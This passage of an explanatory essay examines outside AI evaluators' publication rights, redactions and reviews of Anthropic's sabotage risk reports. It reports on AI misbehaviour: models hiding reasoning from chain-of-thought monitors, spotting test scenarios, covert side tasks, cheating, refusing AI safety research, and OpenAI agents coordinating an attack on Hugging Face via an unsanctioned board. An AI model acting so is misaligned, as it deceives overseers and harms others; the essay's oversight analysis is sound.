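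OpenAI had said that for the first stage it would provide selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour. That is hard to reconcile with access to only one part of one model's training, although the word "selected" gives OpenAI some discretion over what to provide. Outsiders can't settle the dispute from these two accounts, but they know months before Apollo's reports are due that Apollo may be unable to answer the questions it set out to answer. If Apollo had needed OpenAI's permission to complain, outsiders would probably still be expecting a full assessment.

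These rights protect readers only if the developer cannot edit what the evaluator writes under them, including any summary of what was redacted.

### The terms from 2025 to November 2026

The table compares the main arrangements, using the parties' own descriptions where they have published them.

| Arrangement | The developer's power over publication | What the evaluator can publish or disclose |
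|---|---|---|
| METR's GPT-5 evaluation for OpenAI, August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the whole report | METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve it |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Each company approved, redacted or anonymised non-public facts about itself, and could leave silently before approving any. None could block the report | METR described the process and noted redactions it judged highly relevant |
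| METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation for OpenAI, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the post | METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve it |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic could redact evidence but had no veto | METR could share its highest-level conclusions and say that Anthropic had redacted evidence |
| Evaluators new to Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic reviews and signs off reports while the evaluators learn how its models work | Depends on Anthropic's sign-off |
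| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affected its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them, and when OpenAI declined to attest to a fact |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |
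| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI's general position is that it removes confidential details but does not approve whole reports | On the same general position, evaluators can say when OpenAI made large cuts |

Developers have moved unevenly from approving whole reports towards approving particular facts. METR called the Frontier Risk Report a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval. A month later, METR again needed OpenAI's approval to publish its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator's freedom to publish can therefore differ from one report to the next, even with the same company, so readers have to check the terms of each one.

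Anthropic's terms depend on who the evaluator is. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company could not veto what METR published about the safety of its models. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps the right to review and sign off on reports from new firms.

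Requiring Anthropic's sign-off on a new evaluator's report gives Anthropic a veto over it. The requirement is understandable, because a newcomer is more likely to misread a result or publish something sensitive without realising it. But the public has had the least chance to judge new evaluators' work, so their first reports should state whether Anthropic had to approve them.

Nor does the absence of a veto mean that an evaluator can publish freely, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment showed.

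### Did OpenAI keep a veto in November?

The November terms followed a dispute that the press described as a fight over editorial control. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), relying on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over publication during negotiations. Stan, drawing on the same reporting, writes that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

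OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. The terms that Apollo and Transluce later published mostly support this. Transluce has editorial control over its report, and neither organisation mentions a right for OpenAI to block publication. EconoTimes wrote that OpenAI "may remove" confidential information from Apollo's final report, but Apollo wrote that OpenAI may request redactions.

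Requesting a redaction is closer to removing the text than it looks, because under the published terms Transluce has no one outside OpenAI and its foundation to appeal to. Transluce expects that redactions could limit the evidence it can share, so it evidently does not regard them as optional.

One of Transluce's terms, a ban on publishing results on internal-only models, works like a veto. Transluce could not tell the public if it found that such a model had deceived its testers. Outsiders could not get results on these models any other way.

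OpenAI can keep a whole class of results from the public, however unimportant the secrets in them. This power goes beyond protecting trade secrets, but it is not a veto over these evaluators' reports.

Publication matters less to Goodfire's pilot. According to OpenAI, the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, though Goodfire will publish some as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. METR, by contrast, will set its own priorities as it searches OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by rewarding good results) for misbehaviour that the company's tests may have missed. That freedom is valuable, but METR will also need to be free to report what it finds.

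### Talking to employees

Evaluators learn much from employees that is not in any document. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". An engineer may know that a test stopped working in March, or that the figures in a safety document came from an older model. Access to a company's files is less useful when evaluators do not know which ones to ask for.

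In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that embedded evaluators could speak directly to employees, and that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. OpenAI's list of approved employees gives Apollo much less freedom.

Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo has independent proof. If an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had switched off a monitor for two weeks during training, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI to confirm what happened.

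The procedure keeps rumours out of reports and helps catch errors when engineers misremember. But a private interview gives an engineer little protection if the evaluator must later take its contents to the employer. If only four people knew about the monitor, for example, OpenAI's management may infer from Apollo's request for an attestation that one of them talked.

In the autumn of 2026, employees of AI companies had reason to worry about sharing information with outside evaluators. TechCrunch reported on 8 October that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The researchers dispute the accusation. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals showed the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out and so is not a neutral observer.

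If OpenAI's account is right, it was enforcing an ordinary duty of confidentiality. But other employees could conclude that talking to an evaluator is risky without knowing whose account is right. A list of approved employees helps somewhat, because those on it know they may talk. However, the company draws up the list and can leave off the people with the most awkward things to say.

Other controls might discourage even the approved employees from speaking freely. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion in October included having company staff watch embedded teams work. An observer might stop an evaluator from copying trade secrets, but would also stop most employees from criticising their managers if present at an interview. A contract could allow observers near sensitive systems but not in interviews, and require the company to tell all staff in writing that they may answer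 evaluators' questions.

### Why developers want control

Developers want to keep dangerous details and trade secrets out of print, and to have time to fix faults before they become public. They particularly fear that embedded staff could carry secrets to rivals, so they also discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

Developers have good reasons to want some control over what evaluators publish, but different reasons justify different powers. A delay of fixed length gives a developer time to fix faults, and redaction keeps dangerous details and trade secrets out of the report. Developers don't also need a veto over the whole report, because if they can remove every dangerous or secret detail, they have only their reputation left to protect. Apollo's terms reflect this by ruling out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable.

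Enforcing the distinction is harder, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A person with knowledge of the companies' past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, both rivals and people worried that AI development is outrunning human control would want to know how much a company's models speed up its own research.

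A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about METR's November assessment, parts of which Anthropic had redacted. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, defended the redactions in a letter of 4 December. White (2026) wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers", so Anthropic would not give the committee that information or the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

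The argument that publication could accelerate other developers deserves some weight, even from critics. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing the methods behind it could increase the danger. But the argument is also convenient for Anthropic, since publishing any secret that gives it a commercial lead would speed up its competitors. Under this standard, a report would first omit evidence about the most worrying kind of progress. The argument is also much weaker against showing the material in confidence to a few legislators or their technical advisers than against publishing it.

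Cotra also objects to secrecy more broadly, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgements they cannot inspect. If an evaluator reports only that it has seen the evidence and finds the risk low, other researchers cannot challenge its method or improve on it. This is a problem even when the evaluator is honest, because honest experts can still be wrong in a young field.

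In most of these arrangements, the developer decides what counts as a secret. The evaluator can protest, and may be able to tell readers that it did, but no one without a stake in the decision reviews it. A contract could let a third party, such as a government institute with the right security clearance, compare the full and redacted versions and report whether the cuts went further than necessary.

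### The silent exit

So far the developer has let the project go ahead and controlled what is published from it. METR also let companies in its Frontier Risk Report withdraw for any reason until they had approved some of their non-public information for the report. If a company withdrew before then, METR would not mention that it had taken part.

The option to leave was powerful because METR wrote its private report for each company before the company decided what METR could disclose. A company could therefore learn what METR thought of it before deciding whether to leave.

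Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed to the end. For any other developer, readers cannot tell whether METR never asked it, it refused, or it withdrew after reading something it disliked.

METR said it offered the exit because it depends on good working relationships with companies. This dependence influenced both the project's design and smaller decisions. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

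Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is good editing. The other choices hurt readers more, especially the decision to leave out comparisons, since a reader might reasonably want to know which of the four companies has the weakest safeguards. None of these choices required a contractual power. METR stood by its conclusions and said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Its disclosure is one of the most useful in the field because outsiders could not otherwise see the effects it describes.

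### What silence implies

How much a reader should worry when no report appears depends on whether the reader knew a test was under way, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that 20% of models have a serious flaw. An evaluator's tests flag 80% of the flawed models and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. Evaluators test half of all models, chosen without regard to whether they are flawed. Developers suppress every report that flags a problem and allow every clean one. For 1,000 models, the results are:

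| | Flawed | Sound | Total | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tested | 100 | 400 | 500 | 20% |
| Tested and flagged, report suppressed | 80 | 40 | 120 | 67% |
| Tested and clean, report published | 20 | 360 | 380 | 5% |

If testing is secret, a reader who sees no report cannot tell whether a model went untested or its report was suppressed. Of the 620 models in these two groups, 180 are flawed, so the chance that a model with no report is flawed is 180/620, or about 29%. That is not much above the 20% the reader would have assumed anyway.

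If the evaluator announced the test in advance, a reader who sees no report knows that the model is among the 120 with suppressed reports. The chance of a flaw is then 80/120, or 67%. Without an announcement, the reader can't tell that the developer suppressed a report.

A model with a clean report has a 5% chance of being flawed, whether or not the test was secret, but only if developers suppress bad reports without altering them. Suppose they instead make a quarter of the flagged reports look clean by removing evidence or softening the text. This adds 20 flawed and 10 sound models to the published group, which then has 40 flawed models out of 410. The chance that a model with a clean-looking report is flawed almost doubles, to about 10%. Announcing the test does not protect readers against such changes, but redaction summaries help.

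Real projects also end for innocent reasons, such as illness or a shortage of computing power. If one in ten clean reports never appeared for such reasons, the silent group after an announcement would grow to 158 models, 82 of them flawed. A model in that group would then have a 52% chance of being flawed, lower than 67% but still far above 20%. An evaluator could reduce the ambiguity by saying why a project ended.

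The best argument for METR's silent exit is that companies might refuse to take part without it. The same numbers give a rough idea of how such refusals would affect readers. Suppose that announcing every test cut the share of models tested from a half to a quarter. Readers would get 190 clean reports instead of 380, but they would also see 60 announced tests with no published report, 40 of them on flawed models. If testing were secret, they could not single out any flawed model this way. Whether announcing tests would be better overall depends on how many developers would refuse, which nobody has measured. Developers expecting bad results would presumably be the most likely to refuse, so a refusal would also be a warning if evaluators could publish it.

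Allowing silent exits may have been a reasonable concession in a first pilot with four competing companies. It is harder to justify once companies have publicly promised to admit evaluators, because breaking off an announced project now has consequences for them. Medical researchers register clinical trials before starting them, partly so that others can notice missing results. Transluce did something similar when it published its terms with OpenAI before starting work, so readers will be able to notice if its report on the six-week pilot never appears.

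## What can readers check when the evidence is redacted?

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was published, and METR alone controlled its conclusions, but readers saw little of the best evidence for them. METR wanted to learn how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. If a company's models help build their successors, the company may advance faster than anyone can test the results.

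### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

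Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them. These dates are useful because a company may use a model internally for months before launching it, or never launch it, so launches alone give an incomplete record of progress. METR analysed the scores Anthropic supplied and did not ask to run the unreleased models itself.

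### Progress at about twice the earlier rate

Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. AP (2026) described the finding more broadly, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

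The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI uses that index to combine many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This interval understates the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic makes about 13 months of progress at its earlier pace in a year, which is hardly an acceleration, while 2.9 would mean almost three years' worth.

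METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. To explain the difference, it suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, the comparison would also exaggerate the acceleration. However, scores from the newest unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump.

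METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain.

The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all Anthropic's progress. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier rate and the contributions of the different causes add together, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0. Without AI, the company would still progress at about 1.2 times its earlier rate.

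### How METR marked the gaps

METR listed the important evidence in a table that separates what it could discuss from what it could not. The table lets readers tell a conclusion with hidden support from one with none. METR also promised that the table and its notes in the text describe every redaction important to its conclusions. It made a similar promise in its separate review of Anthropic's August risk report.

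The descriptions have to be vague, however. METR said that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Readers can learn from a table that a certain kind of training data influenced the conclusion, but they can't judge how strong that evidence was without knowing whether a figure rose by a tenth or tripled.

The largest gaps concern what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) listed two things missing from the public version: a wide range of other evidence for the acceleration, and METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI. Cotra is a METR employee but did not work on the project or see the unredacted report. METR had also seen no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks,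 as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out.

Mowshowitz read METR as implying that it had a stronger argument than the index but was not allowed to make it. That may be true, but METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. The redacted evidence therefore might not have settled the matter.

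### Which claims an outsider can check

| Claim | What readers can examine | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The estimate, its interval, the results under other assumptions, and scores for public models | Anthropic's scores and dates for unreleased models |
| Progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast overall | The index estimate and its weaknesses | METR's reading of the other evidence |
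| AI causes about 80% of the acceleration | A few remarks from interviews and informal staff polls | Most of METR's reasons |
| No clear bottleneck will stop further acceleration | The conclusion | The analysis of bottlenecks |

The index estimate is the easiest of these claims to check, since outsiders can test public models. But the public models alone do not establish the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at them could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models on METR's chart make that argument hard to sustain, but nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the tests behind those points. Like METR, readers have to trust that Anthropic measured the figures properly, and they also have to trust METR to report them accurately.

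Anthropic's interests do not all favour the same answer. Rapid progress may attract investors, and the company was preparing to list its shares when METR published. But Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The company said in its listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Based on METR's findings, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

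Outsiders can question that inference without seeing the redacted evidence. METR measured the acceleration against a period that may include a slow stretch, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If the fastest rate was 20% above METR's baseline, an index estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.2), well short of the threshold. Readers can raise this objection because METR published its baseline and said what might be wrong with it.

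Cotra also worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the rate of progress. The calculation treats the capability of models as the product of training compute and better algorithms. Since AI is speeding up only the algorithms, they must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, then

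rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

With no extra compute, labour must therefore grow by the square of the acceleration, so a two- to threefold acceleration requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about 10 times, because researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls, and on average they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

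Cotra notes that the two figures agree surprisingly well, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra calls the estimate of ten very uncertain. That estimate is also sensitive to the formula. If labour accounts for two-thirds of the result instead of half, the first step gives a range of about 2.8 to 5.2 times, not 4 to 9. Anyone can redo this calculation because Cotra published the steps.

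Outside readers can't do the same for METR's 80%. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it was due to AI. Readers can see that the testimony conflicts, but not how METR resolved the conflict. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

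Some later evidence doesn't have this problem. On 20 November, METR published results from its tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The post's full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Such tests can show whether models are becoming better at research tasks, but not how much faster a particular company works as a result, because that depends on how its staff use the models and what else slows them down.

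An evaluator could also give two estimates, one from the publishable evidence alone and one from everything it saw. If METR had put AI's share at 50% on the public evidence and 80% on all of it, for example, readers would know how much of the figure they were taking on trust. The developer would lose little, because readers could learn almost nothing about the redacted evidence from the second estimate except whether it raised or lowered the figure. A developer might still object to revealing that in some cases.

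### Parliament asks for the full report

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, gave a similar reason on X. He wrote, in a post that Brinsa quotes from AP's report, that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

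McCandlish's agreement gives the estimate some support, because Anthropic knows what the redacted evidence contains and had reasons to dispute an alarming finding. But the support is weak, because Anthropic is the subject of the assessment and concedes little by agreeing with an estimate that could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. He asked for the complete METR report by 4 December, or an explanation of each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

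Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White gave one general reason for all the redactions rather than explaining each one. White also said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered the findings serious. This makes the refusal harder to defend to a legislature, which now knows that the company considers the problem serious but lacks the evidence to judge how serious it is.

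Byrne (2026) replied the same day and narrowed the request to a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said this did not rule out showing it to a committee in private. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

A confidential copy could still leak, and a parliamentary committee has more political reasons to leak it than METR does. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting committee members read the report in a supervised room without taking copies.

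The committee's members could probably judge whether a redaction protected a trade secret or only spared the company embarrassment. They would need technical advisers to judge whether AI causes 80% of the acceleration, a question on which Anthropic's own researchers disagree. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full report too, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

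### Should anyone accept a verdict on private facts?

Some researchers think an evaluator may draw a conclusion from evidence that only it can see. Others think this is too much to ask of readers. A researcher at Redwood Research who posts on the forum LessWrong as Buck called the practice "evidence-laundering", meaning that an evaluator takes in private evidence and produces a conclusion the developer is willing to have published. Buck did not mean the term as a criticism but expected to replace it because it sounds like one.

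A report fails Buck's test if its conclusion relies on facts it doesn't state, as when an evaluator writes that things look fine on the basis of private facts. An evaluator that publishes a plain fact passes even if readers can't verify it, because they only have to believe that the evaluator isn't lying. METR's index estimate mostly passes, since METR stated the result and how it varied, but the 80% figure fails because most of the reasons for it are missing.

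Evaluators also keep some of their own information private. Buck classifies tests of dangerous capabilities by METR and the UK AI Security Institute as cases where the evaluator's information is withheld, rather than the company's. For example, an evaluator may keep its test questions private so that developers do not train models on them. Requiring evaluators to publish everything would therefore damage some tests.

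Cotra described the opposing ideal, "evidence transparency", in September, before METR's assessment appeared. Under this ideal, evaluators publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Other scientists then have to trust that an evaluator is honest, but they don't have to trust its judgment on every difficult question.

Cotra gives three reasons for this. Companies could learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which they seldom do in private because competitors face legal and social obstacles. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, could help set standards. And readers could tell which evaluators are competent and tough, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones.

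The first reason seems to conflict with Anthropic's, but the two concern different kinds of information. Cotra wants companies to learn from each other, and Cotra's examples are alignment training and monitoring, where copying would make other companies' models safer. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to keep other companies from learning how to do AI research faster. Someone worried about the speed of AI progress could consistently want to publish the first kind of evidence and hold back the second.

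Cotra's third reason is harder for Anthropic to answer. METR could have misjudged AI's share, and no outsider would be able to find the mistake. This is more worrying because METR says much of the evidence can be read in several ways, so another honest team might have arrived at a quite different figure.

The case for a trusted reader is that it can learn things that public evidence would not show. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. Anthropic probably would not have shown anyone its training metrics and its unreleased models' scores if it had expected all of them to be published. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative was no report.

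METR's result also gives some reason to trust its reading of the evidence, because an evaluator that reports something it did not expect is less likely to have been swayed by its expectations. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

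METR, as a single trusted reader, could still misread ambiguous evidence. If that is the main risk, the best remedy is a second expert team that sees the same material and makes its own estimate before learning METR's. If the two teams agreed, the public would have a good reason to believe them without seeing the evidence. If one team estimated 80% and the other 40%, the public would learn that METR's figure depended heavily on judgement.

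Readers have to decide what to assume about evidence they cannot see. Buck notes that when raters treat secrecy as bad news, they encourage companies to disclose more but also let them dismiss the rating as ignorant. The website AI Lab Watch at first rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little about it, and some Google DeepMind staff then found the site less credible. Readers of METR's assessment do not need to assume the worst, because METR saw the evidence and gave its best guess. They would do better to use its central estimate of about two and take its range of 1.3 to 3 seriously.

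### The Hugging Face investigation

Readers got more of the evidence when METR investigated OpenAI. In August 2026, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They examined how OpenAI's agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face over several days. Reed (2026) reports in *METR Probes Six-Day Hugging Face Incident Investigation* that the incident involved tens of thousands of agents and that the investigators worked with more than a thousand transcripts from OpenAI.

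The report has an appendix on its methods but does not include the investigators' prompts or code, so another team could follow the approach but not repeat the analysis exactly, even with the same transcripts. Cotra, one of the three investigators, says that evidence transparency was their "north star" and thinks anyone who reads the report carefully can interpret the incident about as well as its authors. That is an author's opinion, but readers can test it by reading the report, which METR could not say of its work at Anthropic.

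METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI, but the longer access did not give readers more to check. The different subjects probably explain much of the difference in what readers can check. Details of how agents carried out an attack may embarrass a developer, but they do little to help rivals build better models. Evidence about what speeds up research is valuable to every competitor. Because the companies also differed, the comparison can't show whether OpenAI would have allowed more than Anthropic did on the same subject.

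The questions also differed in how far documents could answer them. Transcripts can show what an agent wrote and did, but how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI has to be estimated, because it never happened. Experts with a complete copy of METR's evidence would still disagree about the 80%, though they would at least all be able to check the same material.

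## How do evaluators say in print that a developer is wrong?

An evaluator that cannot publish all the evidence can still tell readers whether it finds a developer's case convincing. The most direct way is an external review, in which the reviewer criticises the developer's own report claim by claim. METR published five such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, two of them in two versions. METR agreed each time that the risk was low, but its opinion of Anthropic's reasoning ranged from mostly sound to inadequate.

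A reviewer can disagree with a developer about four things. Suppose a company concludes that its model cannot run a research project, because the model failed all 20 of the company's trials. A reviewer might object to:

- the conclusion, because the model can in fact run a project;
- the argument, because failing 20 short trials tells us little about what the model could do with more time;
- the evidence, because a software fault spoiled half of the trials;
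- the presentation, because the company ran only 19 trials and counted a cancelled one as a failure.

The conclusion may still be true if the other three are faulty. A reader deciding whether to worry about this model mainly needs to know about the conclusion, but needs to know about the other three to decide whether to trust the company's next report.

### October 2025: agreement with reservations

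Anthropic's pilot report was about sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own against its developer's intentions would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It considered nine ways this could happen, including a model poisoning the training data of future models.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rates each major claim on the information given, the rigour of the analysis, and METR's own agreement. It also grades METR's objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change Anthropic's main conclusion. A significant issue makes a claim meaningfully uncertain but does not overturn the main conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to affect that conclusion. The published review contains nine minor issues,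 three significant issues and no critical issues.

METR objected mainly to Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought Anthropic had not made clear which tasks the claim covered, and that it did not hold for simple reasoning. A model might pursue bad goals "instinctually", without writing anything suspicious in its chain of thought, and a monitor that reads the chain of thought would miss this. This slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion, but METR still thought such hidden reasoning unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

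METR also objected to particular pieces of evidence. Anthropic had cited the ease of tricking Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely evidence at all, since a very capable model might also be easy to trick. METR also doubted that Opus 4 was unreliable at every hour-long software task, because someone could run it a thousand times and take a vote on the answers. Readers might have thought this objection was serious if METR had not explained why it hardly mattered. The method would be too expensive to be practical, and sabotage would take far more ability than an hour-long task.

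An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic addressed many of them before publication by revising its report or giving METR more information. The final version listed 12 issues, some of them new, so fewer than half of the original 23 remained. METR gave these counts in a footnote but did not publish the draft, so readers cannot see what the dropped issues were.

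METR was less careful in wording its agreement. In its summary it agreed that the risk was "low", where Anthropic had claimed "very low but not negligible". Later in the review it agreed that the risk from Anthropic's internal use of Opus 4 was very low. This may only be loose writing, but readers cannot tell whether METR left out "very" in the summary because it had a reservation. In its next review METR repeated Anthropic's phrase in full.

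### March 2026: would the tests have caught anything?

That review covered Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed with the conclusion, but it had doubts about how likely Anthropic's alignment assessment was to catch a misaligned model.

Anthropic had claimed that its assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR agreed with the first claim but was "uncertain" about the second. This was the lowest agreement rating it gave any claim in the review.

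A clean result is weak evidence of safety if the tests would usually miss the problem. Suppose 10% of models have dangerous goals and the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests catch 80% of the dangerous models, a model with a clean result has a 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90), or about 2%, chance of being dangerous. If they catch only 30%, the chance is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.90), or about 7%, which is not much lower than the 10% chance without any tests.

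METR had two reasons for its doubt. First, it expected that Opus 4.6 could recognise the test scenarios as artificial. Anthropic had relied on generating new scenarios for each run, which stops a model from memorising them but not from noticing that they look like tests. Second, METR knew of clear but less serious misbehaviour, such as cheating, that the assessment had not caught, and suspected there was more.

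METR also thought that Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not expect to catch worrying new abilities reliably. Anthropic had made few testable predictions about which long tasks the model would fail, and it had not used strong methods, such as further training, to find out how well the model could disguise its reasoning.

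METR commented on the labels Anthropic gave its five redactions, which readers could not check. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR considered the labels broadly appropriate, but found that one of those four passages contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. It would have labelled the fifth "public safety and operational security" instead of only "public safety". METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside.

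Anthropic answered several objections privately. It had scanned its training environments for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power, and the scan had failed on 4% of them. After Anthropic described further scans and a human check of the environments it had missed, METR reduced its objection from significant to minor. METR dropped another objection when Anthropic explained why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR marked that objection as resolved by private correspondence, so readers know that Anthropic had an answer but can't judge whether it was a good one.

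SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better at this than earlier models. In a private answer, Anthropic then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably worse. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but METR also trusted the report less because it was now slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. That response seems right, because even a mistake that exaggerated the danger is evidence of how carefully Anthropic checks its work.

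METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have known this when it released the model, so METR's agreement in March does not mean that Anthropic had a good enough case at the time of release. The lack of a major incident is also fairly weak evidence. If a dangerous model had a 30% chance of causing a visible incident in that time, seeing none would reduce a 10% risk to about 7%, as the weak test did in the example above.

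### May 2026: right conclusion, inadequate argument

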